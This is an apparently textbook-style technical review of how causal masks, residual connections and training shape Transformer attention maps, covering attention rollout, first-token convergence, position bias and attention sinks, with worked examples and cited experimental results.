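In the first layer's attention map, each column stands for one token of the text. In later layers, each column stands for a vector that already mixes information from several tokens, so heavy attention to position 7 may be attention to information that came from position 2. Researchers combine the maps of successive layers to trace information back to the original tokens. In a causal model, the mask biases this combined map toward the first token far more strongly than it biases any single map.

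### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a way to combine the maps. It treats each attention weight as the share of information that passes from one position to another. To find how much of an input token reaches a given position in layer *L*, one multiplies the weights along each path between them and adds up the results for all the paths. Multiplying the maps as matrices does exactly this:

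$$P = A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

Each row of *P* sums to one, so the result looks like an ordinary attention map, but its columns stand for the original tokens.

People plot rollout because raw maps from the higher layers are often hard to interpret. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and its raw weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between these changes and the raw weights of the final layer was 0.29, compared with 0.71 for rollout. When they used gradients to measure importance instead, the difference was smaller, with 0.46 for raw weights and 0.54 for rollout. For a small version of BERT that classified film reviews, the correlations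 were low for both methods, at 0.09 and 0.13.

That encoder had no causal mask, but the mask-only baseline shows how rollout behaves with one. With three tokens, the baseline's rows are (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.333, 0.333, 0.333). Over two layers, three paths lead from token 3 back to token 1. A path can go straight to token 1 and stay there (0.333 × 1), pass through token 2 (0.333 × 0.5), or stay at token 3 for one layer first (0.333 × 0.333). The weights of the three paths add up to 0.611.

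| Layers | Token 3's share on token 1 | On token 2 | On token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.787 | 0.176 | 0.037 |

No layer in this example prefers any token. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* gives an exact formula for any number of tokens *N* and layers *L*. For the last token's share on the first, it is

$$P_{N1} = \sum_{k=1}^{N}(-1)^{k-1}\binom{N-1}{k-1}\frac{1}{k^{L}}$$

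With three tokens this is $1 - 2/2^L + 1/3^L$, which matches the first column of the table. In a text of 512 tokens, the first token's share is 0.2% after one layer, 1.3% after two, 11% after four, 63% after eight and 94% after twelve. A rollout plot of a 12-layer causal model can therefore have a very bright first column even if every head attends evenly.

Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout favours the initial tokens in a causal decoder. They recommended first normalising the weights by the receptive field, the set of positions that attention can cover, but gave no formula. One simple version divides each column by the number of queries that can attend to it (3, 2 and 1 in the example) and rescales the rows. The first token's share then starts at 0.18 but rises to 0.39 and 0.57 over the next two layers. Correcting each layer separately slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because the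 drift comes from multiplying the layers' attention matrices. Comparing the final rollout with the baseline's rollout at the same depth would be a better correction.

### Why the weight collects on the first token

Wu and colleagues proved that this drift also occurs when attention is uneven. Their result covers networks built only from attention layers, with one head per layer and weight matrices of bounded size. Under a causal mask, as the number of layers grows without limit, the rollout of every token converges to the first token, whatever the text.

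The proof treats the mask as a set of one-way links between tokens. One can read a row of the rollout as a random walk from the last layer down to the input. At each layer, the walk either stays where it is or moves to an earlier token, with probabilities given by the attention weights. Once it reaches token 1 it has to stay, because token 1 can attend only to itself. The softmax gives every allowed position a nonzero weight, so each step has at least some minimum chance ε of landing on token 1, and the chance of avoiding token 1 falls to zero as the number of layers grows.

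The same reasoning gives a rate. For the walk to end at token *j*, it must avoid all *j* − 1 earlier tokens at every step, and each of them attracts it with a probability of at least ε. Wu and colleagues number the layers from 0 to *t*, and their bound is

$$P_{ij} \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^{t}$$

for every token *j* after the first, where *C* is a constant below 1. Later tokens lose their share faster than earlier ones.

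This rate is a poor guide to real models. If the scores in a row differ by at most *R*, an allowed weight can be as small as $1/(Ne^{R})$. With 512 tokens and an *R* of 8, the bound for the second token halves about once every million layers. Even with equal scores, the bound takes about 355 layers to halve, although the exact formula above puts 94% of the weight on the first token after twelve layers. The theorem proves what the rollout converges to, but how fast it converges depends on the actual weights.

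Other masks change where the rollout converges or how quickly. With a sliding window, it still converges to the first token of the whole text, rather than to the first token in each window, but more slowly because the walk may need many steps to get there. With a window of 128 tokens, each layer can move the walk back by at most 127 positions, so 32 layers cover at most 4,064. In a longer text, the last token's rollout has a weight of exactly zero on the first token at that depth, although the theorem shows that it converges to that token as depth grows without limit. With a prefix mask, the weight converges to the prefix tokens as a group, and each keeps a lasting share because they can all attend to one another.

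For three tokens and equal scores, the last token's share on the first develops as follows.

| Mask | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.333 | 0.611 | 0.787 |
| Causal sliding window, width 2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Prefix of two tokens | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.481 |

In the last row, the second token always has the same share as the first, so both approach one half.

### The balance with distance decay

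A decay mask with a penalty of *m* per step pulls the other way, toward nearby tokens. Over several layers, the number of paths also matters. With *t* + 1 layers, the number of paths to a token *x* positions back is

$$\binom{t+x}{x}$$

Only one path leads from a token to itself, since it has to stay put in every layer. With 12 layers, 12 paths lead to the token one step back and 78 to the token two steps back. Every path to the same token pays the same total penalty, *mx*, however it divides the distance among the layers. Wu and colleagues therefore show that the rollout weight stays within constant factors of

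$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}$$

This expression first rises with distance and then falls. Its peak is at about

$$x^{*} = \frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

Adding layers moves the peak toward the beginning of the text, while a stronger penalty *m* moves it toward the end. With *m* at 0.8, the peak is about 9 tokens back for 12 layers and 25 for 32 layers. With *m* at 0.01 and 32 layers, it would be about 3,100 tokens back, so in a shorter text the weight is concentrated near the start.

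The case of equal scores explains the peak. Far from the start of the text, each layer moves the walk back by $1/(e^m-1)$ tokens on average, or 0.82 tokens if *m* is 0.8. After 32 layers, the walk has moved back about 26 tokens on average, and few walks end where they began. The rollout can therefore have a dim diagonal even if every attention map in the model is brightest on the diagonal. When scores differ, the constant factors can shift the peak, so the formula is only a guide.

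Wu and colleagues derive a similar result for rotary encoding, under the narrow conditions described earlier. Here the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so covering a distance in four equal steps gives a quarter of the total penalty of covering it in one. The formula applies the one-step penalty for the whole distance to every path, up to a constant, so it probably understates how far back the weight can spread in a deep model.

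### Retrieval experiments

The theorems describe where information could come from. To test whether trained networks behave accordingly, Wu and colleagues used the retrieval task described earlier, with its eight item-label pairs and a query item. Each network consisted of single-head attention layers followed by a small classifier. In the first experiment, the matching item was equally likely to be at any of the eight positions, so the training data did not favour any position.

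The test sequences used items from classes that the network had not seen in training, so the network had to find the answer in the sequence. Wu and colleagues put identical items at two positions and counted the label at one of them as correct. They then swapped which position counted as correct and compared the accuracies. Since the items are identical, any difference is a preference for position. They compared the first position with the middle, the first with the last, and the middle with the last, using test sets of 10,000 sequences each, and averaged the results over five training runs.

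The preference for early positions grew with the number of layers, with or without a position encoding. It was much smaller when the middle position was compared with the last than when either was compared with the first. The decay mask and rotary encoding both reduced the preference, the decay mask more strongly. The results match the direction the theory predicts, but the experiments measured retrieval accuracy rather than rollout, and the networks had no residual connections or feed-forward steps between attention layers.

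A second experiment tested an earlier hypothesis that a causal mask lets a model imitate an ordinary position encoding. If so, a network with no other position information should be able to learn to favour any part of the sequence. As described earlier, two-layer networks of this kind, trained with the answer at either end, learned to favour only the first position. Wu and colleagues also trained networks on data in which the answer was always first, always in the middle or always last. Networks with only the causal mask favoured the beginning in all three cases, while those with a position encoding learned to favour the position where the answer appeared in training.

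This is good evidence that the mask makes a preference for early positions much easier to learn. It is weaker evidence that a causal mask can't supply general position information, because a full Transformer also has feed-forward layers, which could turn a weak position signal into a usable one.

The second experiment also produced a U-shaped curve, with better retrieval at the start and end than in the middle. Large language models show the same pattern, known as "lost in the middle", on long prompts. These small networks showed it only when they had a position encoding and the answers in the training data were at the two ends, so both the data and the architecture contributed.

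### Adding the residual connection

The main objection to the convergence theorems is that they leave out parts of the Transformer and assume unlimited depth. In practice, deep language models do not depend only on their first token. The feed-forward steps are the less serious omission because they cannot move information between positions, as *Lost in the Middle at Birth* points out. They do, however, change the vectors that later layers use to compute attention scores.

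The residual connection matters more, because it carries each token's own vector forward unchanged. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares repeated mixing to paints on a palette, which swirl together and eventually blend into one colour. A residual connection slows the blending by adding each token's own vector back after every round.

Abnar and Zuidema had already included it in their rollout by averaging each map with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, let the proportions vary from layer to layer:

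$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t\,A^{(t)}$$

Here λ is the relative strength of the attention step. Abnar and Zuidema's version sets it to one half everywhere, and Wu and colleagues' theorems correspond to setting it to 1. With one half, the three-token example becomes:

| Layers | Token 3's share on token 1 | On token 2 | On token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
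| 3 | 0.453 | 0.251 | 0.296 |
| 4 | 0.565 | 0.238 | 0.198 |
| 24 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

After two or three layers, the row is U-shaped, with the lowest share in the middle. By the fourth layer, the rise on the right has disappeared, and by the 24th, almost all the weight is on the first token. A residual connection of fixed strength only delays this convergence.

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove this in general. If the values of λ add up to infinity over unlimited depth, as they do when λ is 0.1 in every layer, the rollout still converges to the first token. If they add up to a finite number, as they do when λ halves from layer to layer, every token keeps some weight on itself. A real model has a finite number of layers, so its total is always finite and the theorem does not show which case it resembles. In practice, the outcome depends on the size of λ. After 12 layers and 512 tokens,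 the last token's rollout weight on itself is about 0.02% if λ is one half and 28% if λ is 0.1.

For a fixed number of layers, they prove that additional layers tend to move weight toward the start, while a stronger residual connection or a position encoding that favours nearby tokens tends to move it toward the end. The proofs assume that early queries give at least as much weight to any opening stretch of the text as later queries do, which holds almost exactly in the averaged maps of the models they tested. These tendencies don't guarantee a U-shape. In one of their counterexamples, the last of three tokens gives 98% of its attention to the second, and 84% of the final weight ends up on that middle token.

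### Comparison with measured influence

To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues studied ten trained language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and between 28 and 80 layers. Five use ALiBi, and the others use rotary encoding in all or some of their layers. They estimated λ from the lengths of the vectors in each layer:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert x+a\rVert + \lVert a\rVert - \lVert x\rVert}{2\,\lVert x+a\rVert}$$

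where *x* is the vector carried forward by the residual connection and *a* is the output of the attention step. If *x* has length 10 and *a* has length 2 at a right angle to it, λ is 0.11.

For the ALiBi models, the analysis set all the content-based scores to zero, which left only the mask and the fixed distance penalties. That isn't possible with rotary encoding, because it acts by rotating the queries and keys. For the rotary models, the analysis used average attention over many texts, adjusted for the values each token contributes.

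They compared each rollout with the measured influence of every input token on the model's next-word prediction. They measured influence mainly by the gradient, which is how much the probability of the predicted word responds to a small change in a token's input vector. The distance between a rollout and the measured influence is how far, on average, influence would have to move along the text to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length.

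| Treatment of the residual connection | Mean distance to gradient influence | Mean distance to token-removal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Left out (λ = 1) | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Fixed (λ = ½) | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Estimated for each layer | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The gradient results are averages over 30 model-dataset combinations, with 256-token texts. The token-removal test, which zeroes one input vector at a time, covered the ten models on one dataset. The two measures of influence differ by 0.06 on average, so the estimated version is close to the limit of what this comparison can detect.

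The improvement looks larger than it is. With λ at 1, the rollout puts most of its weight near the first token, so a distance of 0.62 mainly reflects how far the measured influence lies from the start. Even a flat profile could not be more than 0.5 away from any other profile. The comparison therefore rules out convergence to the first token more clearly than it confirms the curve's exact shape. In texts of 2,048 tokens, the estimated version was again the closest for every model, but for some models the fixed version was nearly as close. For the smaller BLOOM model, the distances were 0.14 for the estimated version and 0.15 for the fixed one.

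Herasimchyk and colleagues obtained stronger evidence from an intervention. They multiplied the output of every attention step by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and predicted how the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would change. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted changes were usually too large. In MPT-7B, for example, weaker attention was predicted to raise the last 26 tokens' share of influence by 8.9 percentage points, but it rose by 1.6. The theory keeps the attention maps fixed, whereas in the real model a change in one layer also alters attention in later layers.

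### What is there before training

Because Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate λ from trained models, their results cannot show how much of the U-shape precedes training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* objects to their argument on these grounds and looks at untrained models instead. Its formula for the baseline extends to a residual connection of fixed strength. For very long texts without residual connections, it reduces to

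$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(L-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{L-1}$$

where *x* is the position as a fraction of the text and ρ is the density of influence on the last token. With one layer the density is flat, and with more layers it rises steeply toward the start. The residual connection adds a separate spike at the last token.

In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with texts of 2,048 tokens, the gradient influence followed the predicted curve with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that this formula is a special case of theirs, with even attention and the same λ in every layer. The special case predicts a curve that falls steadily and then jumps at the last token, whereas in trained models a broader stretch of recent tokens often has extra influence.

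The trained version of the same Qwen2 model kept the overall U-shape and added sharp local peaks. To identify their source, *Lost in the Middle at Birth* joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators. The trained model's peaks lined up with the document boundaries, while the untrained model's curve stayed smooth. The broad U-shape is therefore present before training, but the response to document boundaries is learned.

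## Heavy attention to the first token: learned or caused by the mask

In many heads of a trained language model, the first column of the attention map is far brighter than the rest. "Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" (2023) named this pattern the attention sink. A causal mask by itself brightens the first column slightly in a single map and strongly in a rollout over many layers. Even in a single map, the sink is much too large to be caused by the mask alone.

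### How large the sink is

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* counts a head as a sink head if the first token's weight, averaged over all rows, exceeds 0.3. The sink rate is the percentage of heads that qualify. For a text of 64 tokens, the first token's average weight in the mask-only baseline is 0.074, so a sink head gives the first token at least four times as much weight as the mask alone would. The paper reports the sink rates of four trained models on ordinary text, on random tokens, and on a single repeated token.

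| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

If all the other tokens have equal scores, the first token reaches an average weight of 0.3 when its score is about 2.2 higher than theirs, which gives it nine times the weight of any other token in the row. In the narrow untrained model described earlier, scores have a standard deviation of 0.31, so a lead of 2.2 would be seven standard deviations. The first token would also need that lead for almost every query.

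The high rates for random tokens show that the sink doesn't depend on the meaning of the text. With repeated tokens, the sink disappears from three of the four models, even though the mask is the same. These three use rotary encoding, which adds no position information to the token vectors. Averaging identical value vectors gives the same vector, so every copy of the token has the same vector in every layer, and the first copy's key does not stand out. Without any position encoding, each weight in row *i* would be exactly 1/*i*, as in the mask-only baseline. With rotary encoding, the weights vary with distance, but the study proves that no token can keep a large share of the attention as the text grows, provided the queries and keys have limited length.

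GPT-2 XL keeps its sink because it adds a learned vector for each position, which makes the first copy of a repeated token different from the others. In a further test with repeated tokens, swapping the vectors for positions 1 and 5 lowered the first token's sink rate from 62% to 1.4%, while the fifth token's rate was 58%. In this model, the sink follows the learned vector for position 1, even when that vector is moved to another position.

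The study also found that, from an early layer of Llama 3 8B onwards, the hidden vector of the first token, the sink, is much longer than those of other tokens, while its keys and values are shorter. The first token gets a high score because its keys point in nearly the same direction as most queries, but it adds little to the output because its value vectors are short.

### How the mask affects the location

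Wu and colleagues argue that sinks form at tokens that can pass information to all the others, either directly or through intermediate tokens. Only the first token can do this under a causal mask, but every prefix token can under a prefix mask. They predict sinks at these positions and report finding them in small attention networks trained on the retrieval task described earlier, which uses 17-token sequences. They measured how often a token received more than 0.2 of a query's attention.

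Equal attention scores would produce part of this result. Under a causal mask, they give the first token a weight above 0.2 in the first four of the 17 rows, and they give no token after the fourth a weight above 0.2 in any row. The networks with a six-token prefix provide better evidence, because equal scores there would give every token a weight of at most one sixth. These networks also formed sinks on the prefix tokens, so those heavy weights must come from training.

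*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* tested a five-token prefix in a language model. The sink appeared on only one token, which could be any of the five. Wu and colleagues describe this result as sinks on all the prefix tokens, which seems true only on average over many texts. Either way, the prefix mask allowed the sink to appear in more positions, but something else determined which token became the sink.

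The convergence theorems explain less about the sink's strength, because they concern the rollout over many layers and also hold for the mask-only baseline, which has no sink in any of its attention maps.

Sliding-window attention helps narrow down what makes the first token special. Language models trained with a window formed a sink on the first token of the whole text but usually not on the oldest token in each later window. Models with small windows formed no sink. The oldest token in a window is visible to every query up to the window's end, just as the first token is to the earliest queries. But unlike the first token, which has attended only to itself, it has already attended to the tokens before it.

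### Unequal variance as the cause

Li and colleagues argue that this difference causes the sink. In an untrained model, it gives the first token's output the highest variance, and they suggest that the model then learns to attend heavily to that token because it already stands out.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds a similar decline in a trained model. When the researchers fed random inputs to Llama 2 7B, the variance of the attention output in layer 1 dropped sharply after the first token. The sink appears in layer 2.

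*What Makes Position Zero Special?* measured a related quantity, the length of the first layer's attention output, in Llama 3.1 8B without a start token. The length was 0.87 for the first token, 0.82 for the second, 0.66 for the ninth and 0.59 for the 65th. To explain this, the study assumes that all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine similarity α to a common direction. The expected squared length of the output is then

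$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

where $p_j$ is the weight on token *j*. The first token gives itself all its attention, so its sum is 1. Later tokens spread their attention, so their sums are smaller. If α is zero and the weights are equal, the formula reduces to the earlier rule that variance falls as 1/*i*, and the first output would be eight times as long as the 65th. In the real model it is only about 1.5 times as long, because averaging does not cancel the part that all the values share. The model therefore has to amplify a fairly small difference to produce a strong sink.

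*What Makes Position Zero Special?* also describes an intervention from *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. When the researchers blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier positions, a sink formed on that token. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output had the same effect, but increasing the length of its vector did not. This is strong evidence that, in trained models, a sink forms on a token because its attention output is unmixed, wherever the token occurs in the text. It doesn't show how the models came to respond to that output this way.

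Li and colleagues tested the variance explanation by training small Llama-style models with 12 layers and 12 heads for 200,000 steps. In two of the models, they multiplied the attention output at each position by a factor that cancels the expected decline in variance.

| Model | Factor at position *i* | Sink rate | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | high | 21.33 | 30.36 |
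| Amplified | $\sqrt{i}$ | much lower | 21.95 | 28.70 |
| Attenuated | $\sqrt{i/2048}$ | near zero | 21.02 | 30.48 |

The intervention shows that changing the size of the attention output can prevent the sink. However, unequal variance alone does not easily explain why the two modified models differ. Their factors differ only by a constant of about 45, so both models equalise the variance across positions to the same degree at the start of training, and both should have removed the sink equally well if unequal variance were the only cause. The overall size of the attention output relative to the residual vector probably matters too. In the attenuated model, the first token's attention output is 45 times smaller than usual, which leaves later steps with little of the unmixed signal to amplify.

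The experiment also changes more than the variance at initialisation, because the factors remain throughout training, when attention is no longer even, and make the size of the output depend directly on position. The variance difference is present from the first training step, but the sink takes much longer to appear.

### How training produces the sink

To find out when sinks appear, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* trained small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings. With the standard setup of 20,000 steps and 5 billion tokens, the sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew. The table shows how changes to the setup affected the final sink rate on the first token. Validation loss measures prediction error on text outside the training data.

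| Change to the setup | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learning rate cut to a quarter | 2.9% | 3.92 |
| Learning rate cut to a quarter, four times as many steps | 6.3% | 3.67 |
| Weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| Weight decay raised to 5 | 0.0% | 5.24 |
| Softmax replaced with unnormalised sigmoid | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Softmax replaced with normalised sigmoid | 30.2% | 3.74 |
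| Learned key with a value of zero added to each head | 0.0% | 3.72 |

The mask was the same in all these models, so it cannot explain why their sink rates range from zero to 41%. Differences in how well the models predict don't explain the range either. The model with the lowest loss had only a third of the standard model's sink rate. Moderate weight decay, a penalty on large weights, more than doubled the rate but made prediction slightly worse. The amount of data also mattered, since the sink rate stayed below 1% with only 50 or 100 million different training tokens.

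Position encoding had less effect. Sinks formed with every type the study tried. ALiBi, which penalises attention to distant tokens, still reached 20.8%, and a model with no position encoding reached 20.4%. A model can therefore learn to identify the first token from the causal mask alone.

In larger models, attention sinks can keep growing for a long time. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* trained models with about a billion parameters, with and without a start token.

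| Training text | Sink rate with start token | Sink rate without start token |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens | 36% | 10% |
| 100 billion tokens | 77% | 80% |

The study suggests that the start token makes the sink form faster because it simplifies the prediction at the first position. After a start token, the model only has to learn how often each word begins a text. Without one, it has to predict the second token from whichever token comes first, and learning this may interfere with forming the sink.

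The study traced the mechanism to the model's first two layers. The attention step gives the first token an output that isn't mixed with information from other tokens, and the feed-forward steps amplify this into a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text. Later layers normalise each vector before computing its key, so the key depends mainly on the vector's direction. In each later layer, the first token's key is therefore almost the same for every text, and many heads can learn queries that match it.

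The vector's length also helps keep its direction stable during training. A small update at right angles to the vector changes the normalised vector by the update's size divided by the vector's length. The same update therefore turns a vector ten times as long only a tenth as much.

Removing the start token from trained Llama models supports this account. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average sink rate fell from 90% to 79% across all layers, but only from 91.5% to 90.9% from the third layer onwards. The first two layers relied partly on the start token, but the model could still form a sink at the first position without it.

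Mistral 7B's sink rate, by contrast, fell from 87% to 2% when the researchers removed the start token. They attribute this to sliding-window attention, which hides the first token from most queries and so would make the model less likely to learn a sink based on position. But the window alone does not explain the drop, because the small windowed models described earlier did form sinks on the first token in test sequences without a start token.

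How the developers packed the training text may matter more. If Mistral's training sequences always began with a start token, the model may have come to rely on it, as the small models in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* did. Confirming this would require Mistral's developers to disclose how they packed the data.

### Whether the sink is useful

A head often has nothing relevant to attend to. For example, a head that attends to earlier copies of the current word will have no match for most tokens. The softmax still forces its weights to sum to one, so the head adds something to the token's vector unless the values it receives are close to zero or cancel out. Attending to a sink with a short value vector lets the head add almost nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims to prove that softmax attention requires a sink for what it calls trigger-conditional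 tasks.

The learned-key experiment supports the idea that the sink takes up attention a head does not need elsewhere. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* gave each head an extra key that belonged to no token and fixed its value vector at zero. In the trained model, 73% of heads had a sink on this key and none had one on the first token. This model predicted slightly better than the ordinary one.

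The researchers then fixed the extra key's value at a nonzero setting. When that value was large enough, the sink returned to the first token. In one version, the extra key's sink rate fell to 1.5% and the first token's rose to 25.9%. Adding a learned value without a key left the sink on the first token, with a sink rate of 17.5%. Training therefore seems to direct spare attention to where it least affects the output.

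*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* proposes that sinks have the broader benefit of slowing the mixing of token vectors over many layers, because each token takes less from the others. In Gemma 7B, changing one word of a prompt altered the other tokens' vectors more when the start token was absent. In the Llama 3.1 family, the larger models had more sink heads. Small models also formed stronger sinks when trained on longer texts, as expected if sinks limit mixing, since longer texts give each token more to mix with.

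This evidence fits the explanation but does not establish it. Removing the start token from a model that normally has one changes more than the amount of mixing, and the Llama models differ in width and training as well as depth. Even if a sink reduces mixing, training may have produced it for another reason.

Results with sigmoid attention show that models do not need a sink. A sigmoid gives each token a weight between zero and one independently of the others, so a head can give every token a low weight. At about a billion parameters, a model with unnormalised sigmoid attention had a sink rate of 2.5%, compared with 45.1% for an ordinary model. Its validation loss was 3.10, compared with 3.07 for the ordinary model.

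Restoring normalisation in the smaller sigmoid model brought the sink back, which supports the idea that forcing weights to sum to one produces sinks. But it does not rule out Li and colleagues' explanation. Without normalisation, an untrained head sums values instead of averaging them, so its output grows with position, and the first token no longer has the highest variance.

Gated attention keeps the softmax but multiplies the attention output by a learned gate. A head can contribute almost nothing by setting the gate near zero, so it doesn't need a token with a short value vector. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* compared this design with an ordinary model and with a method called force-sink masking, which reserves some coordinates for the first token and the rest for the other tokens. In the table, accuracy is the average over five benchmarks for models trained on 20 billion tokens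 at the same learning rate.

| Model | Sink rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.1% | 52.3% |
| Gated attention | 0.5% | 54.6% |
| Force-sink masking | 71.3% | 54.6% |

The models with the fewest and the most sinks were equally accurate, and both outperformed the ordinary one, so a high sink rate is not necessary for good performance. Among the study's three ordinary models, trained at different learning rates, the one with the lowest sink rate (33.2%) had the highest average accuracy (54.0%). The study's claim that more sinks consistently go with better performance is therefore doubtful for these models.

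These results suggest that a head benefits from being able to contribute nothing, and that a sink is only one way to do this. Li and colleagues' attenuated model is harder to explain this way, because it has neither a gate nor an extra key and still predicted text well with almost no sink. But their measure covers only the first token, so the model could have formed sinks on other tokens.

### Sinks on other tokens

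One way to sum up the evidence is that the mask makes the first token a likely location for an attention sink, and training determines how strong the sink becomes. This summary fits ordinary causal language models, but it fits less well for models in which the sink forms at another position.

BERT also forms sinks, although it has no causal mask. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues found in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) that more than half the attention in several of its middle layers went to separator tokens, which mark the end of a piece of text. Most of their inputs had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so evenly spread attention would have given the pair about 1.6%. The researchers also found that small changes in the attention to separators hardly affected the model's output. Li and colleagues cite this work for the idea that such attention is a "no-op", meaning the head does nothing.

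Neither the mask nor unequal variance from causal averaging can explain why BERT's sinks fall on separators. The mask treats all real tokens alike, and every BERT token averages over the whole text. Separators are easy to recognise, though, because they appear in every input and always start with the same token vector. The blank image patches discussed earlier also show that a sink can form on an uninformative part of the input other than the first token.

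Changes to the training data can also move the sink while the causal mask stays the same. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* trained models with the same token at one position in every sequence, and with random tokens at the start.

| Training sequences | Sink rate on token 1 | On token 2 | On token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed token at position 1 | 74.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed token at position 2 | 0% | 69.0% | 0% |
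| Fixed token at position 3 | 0% | 0% | 69.6% |
| Random tokens at positions 1 and 2 | 2.0% | 14.1% | not reported |

Position 1 was still visible to the most queries, and its attention output still came only from itself, but after training the sink formed on the fixed token. The sinks on fixed tokens were also much stronger than the 18.2% in the standard setup. This suggests that being recognisable can matter more than the advantages the mask gives the first token.

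This effect has a limit. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) inserted a fixed token at different positions during training. The inserted token became the sink instead of the first token when it was at position 2, but the first token remained the sink when the inserted token was at about position 16 or later.

It is unclear why the limit is so low. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, a token at position 16 is invisible to only 15 queries, or less than 1%. One possible reason is that the tokens before the inserted one also have spare attention. If training makes the first token a sink for those early queries, later queries can use it too. The mask would then have an indirect role, by preventing the earliest tokens from attending to the inserted one.

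Some models have no visible sink because they include a learned sink term in the softmax. The simplest version adds a constant *b* for each head:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{e^b + \sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

This works like an extra token with a score of *b* and a value of zero. In the last row of the earlier four-token example, the exponentials are 3, 1, 2 and 4, which sum to 10. If $e^b$ is 30, the weights become 0.075, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. They sum to 0.25, and the sink term takes the remaining 0.75. The heatmap shows four dim cells and no bright column, although most of the head's attention goes to the sink.

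Rescaling this row to sum to one would give the original weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and hide the sink term. Plotting the missing share as an extra column is better. The learned key described above works the same way, except that its score also depends on the query.

Attention maps from gated models need a different correction. Each row still sums to one, but the gate acts after the map, so the weights do not show how much of the attention output the model uses. If the gate scales that output by 0.02, even a row with most of its weight on a few tokens has almost no effect. Low attention to the first token therefore does not mean that all the heads in a gated model are active.

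The evidence therefore suggests that the mask mainly affects where the sink forms. Softmax training tends to produce a sink when a head has no other way to contribute nothing. The sink usually forms on a token that most queries can attend to and that the model can recognise in any text. A causal mask gives the first token both properties, which makes it the usual location. A separator in BERT or a fixed token near the start of a sequence can also have both without being first. This explanation is least certain for Li and colleagues' attenuated model. Measuring the attention to every token in that model, rather than only the first, would show whether its sink disappeared or moved.

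## Tests that separate learned patterns from masking effects

Researchers can adapt most of the experiments on attention sinks to other patterns in an attention map. Some tests need only the recorded attention weights, while others need new runs with different model weights, inputs or masks. A map should pass the earlier checks for software faults before researchers apply any of these tests.

### Dividing each weight by its mask-only value

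The simplest test compares each weight with the value it would have if the head had no preferences. If the mask leaves $n_i$ positions open to token *i*, the mask-only baseline gives each of them a weight of $1/n_i$. The corrected weight is therefore

$$r_{ij} = n_i A_{ij}$$

A ratio of 1 means the attended token gets an even share. A weight of 0.10 is half the baseline of 0.20 at the fifth token of a text, but twenty times the baseline of 0.005 at the two-hundredth token.

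With padding, the number of allowed positions differs from the row number. If 50 padding tokens come before the text, row 60 of the map belongs to the tenth real token, which can attend to ten positions. A weight of 0.10 is then an even share, but dividing it by 1/60 would make it look like six times the baseline. In a sliding window, the number of allowed positions stops growing once the window is full. Counting the allowed cells in each row of the mask gives the right number in every case. If the model also subtracts a fixed penalty for distance, the baseline should include the penalty.

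The maximum ratio increases with the row number. A head that puts all its attention on one token has a ratio of 5 in row 5 and 200 in row 200, so late rows dominate any average of ratios. Comparing rows of similar length helps, as does reporting the raw weight next to the ratio.

An attention sink distorts the other ratios in its row. Suppose a sink receives 0.9 of the attention in row 200. The other 199 tokens share the remaining 0.1, so an even split gives each of them a ratio of about 0.1. If one of them gets five times the weight of each of the others, its ratio is only 0.49. By this measure, the head seems to give that token little attention, even though the token gets more than any other except the sink.

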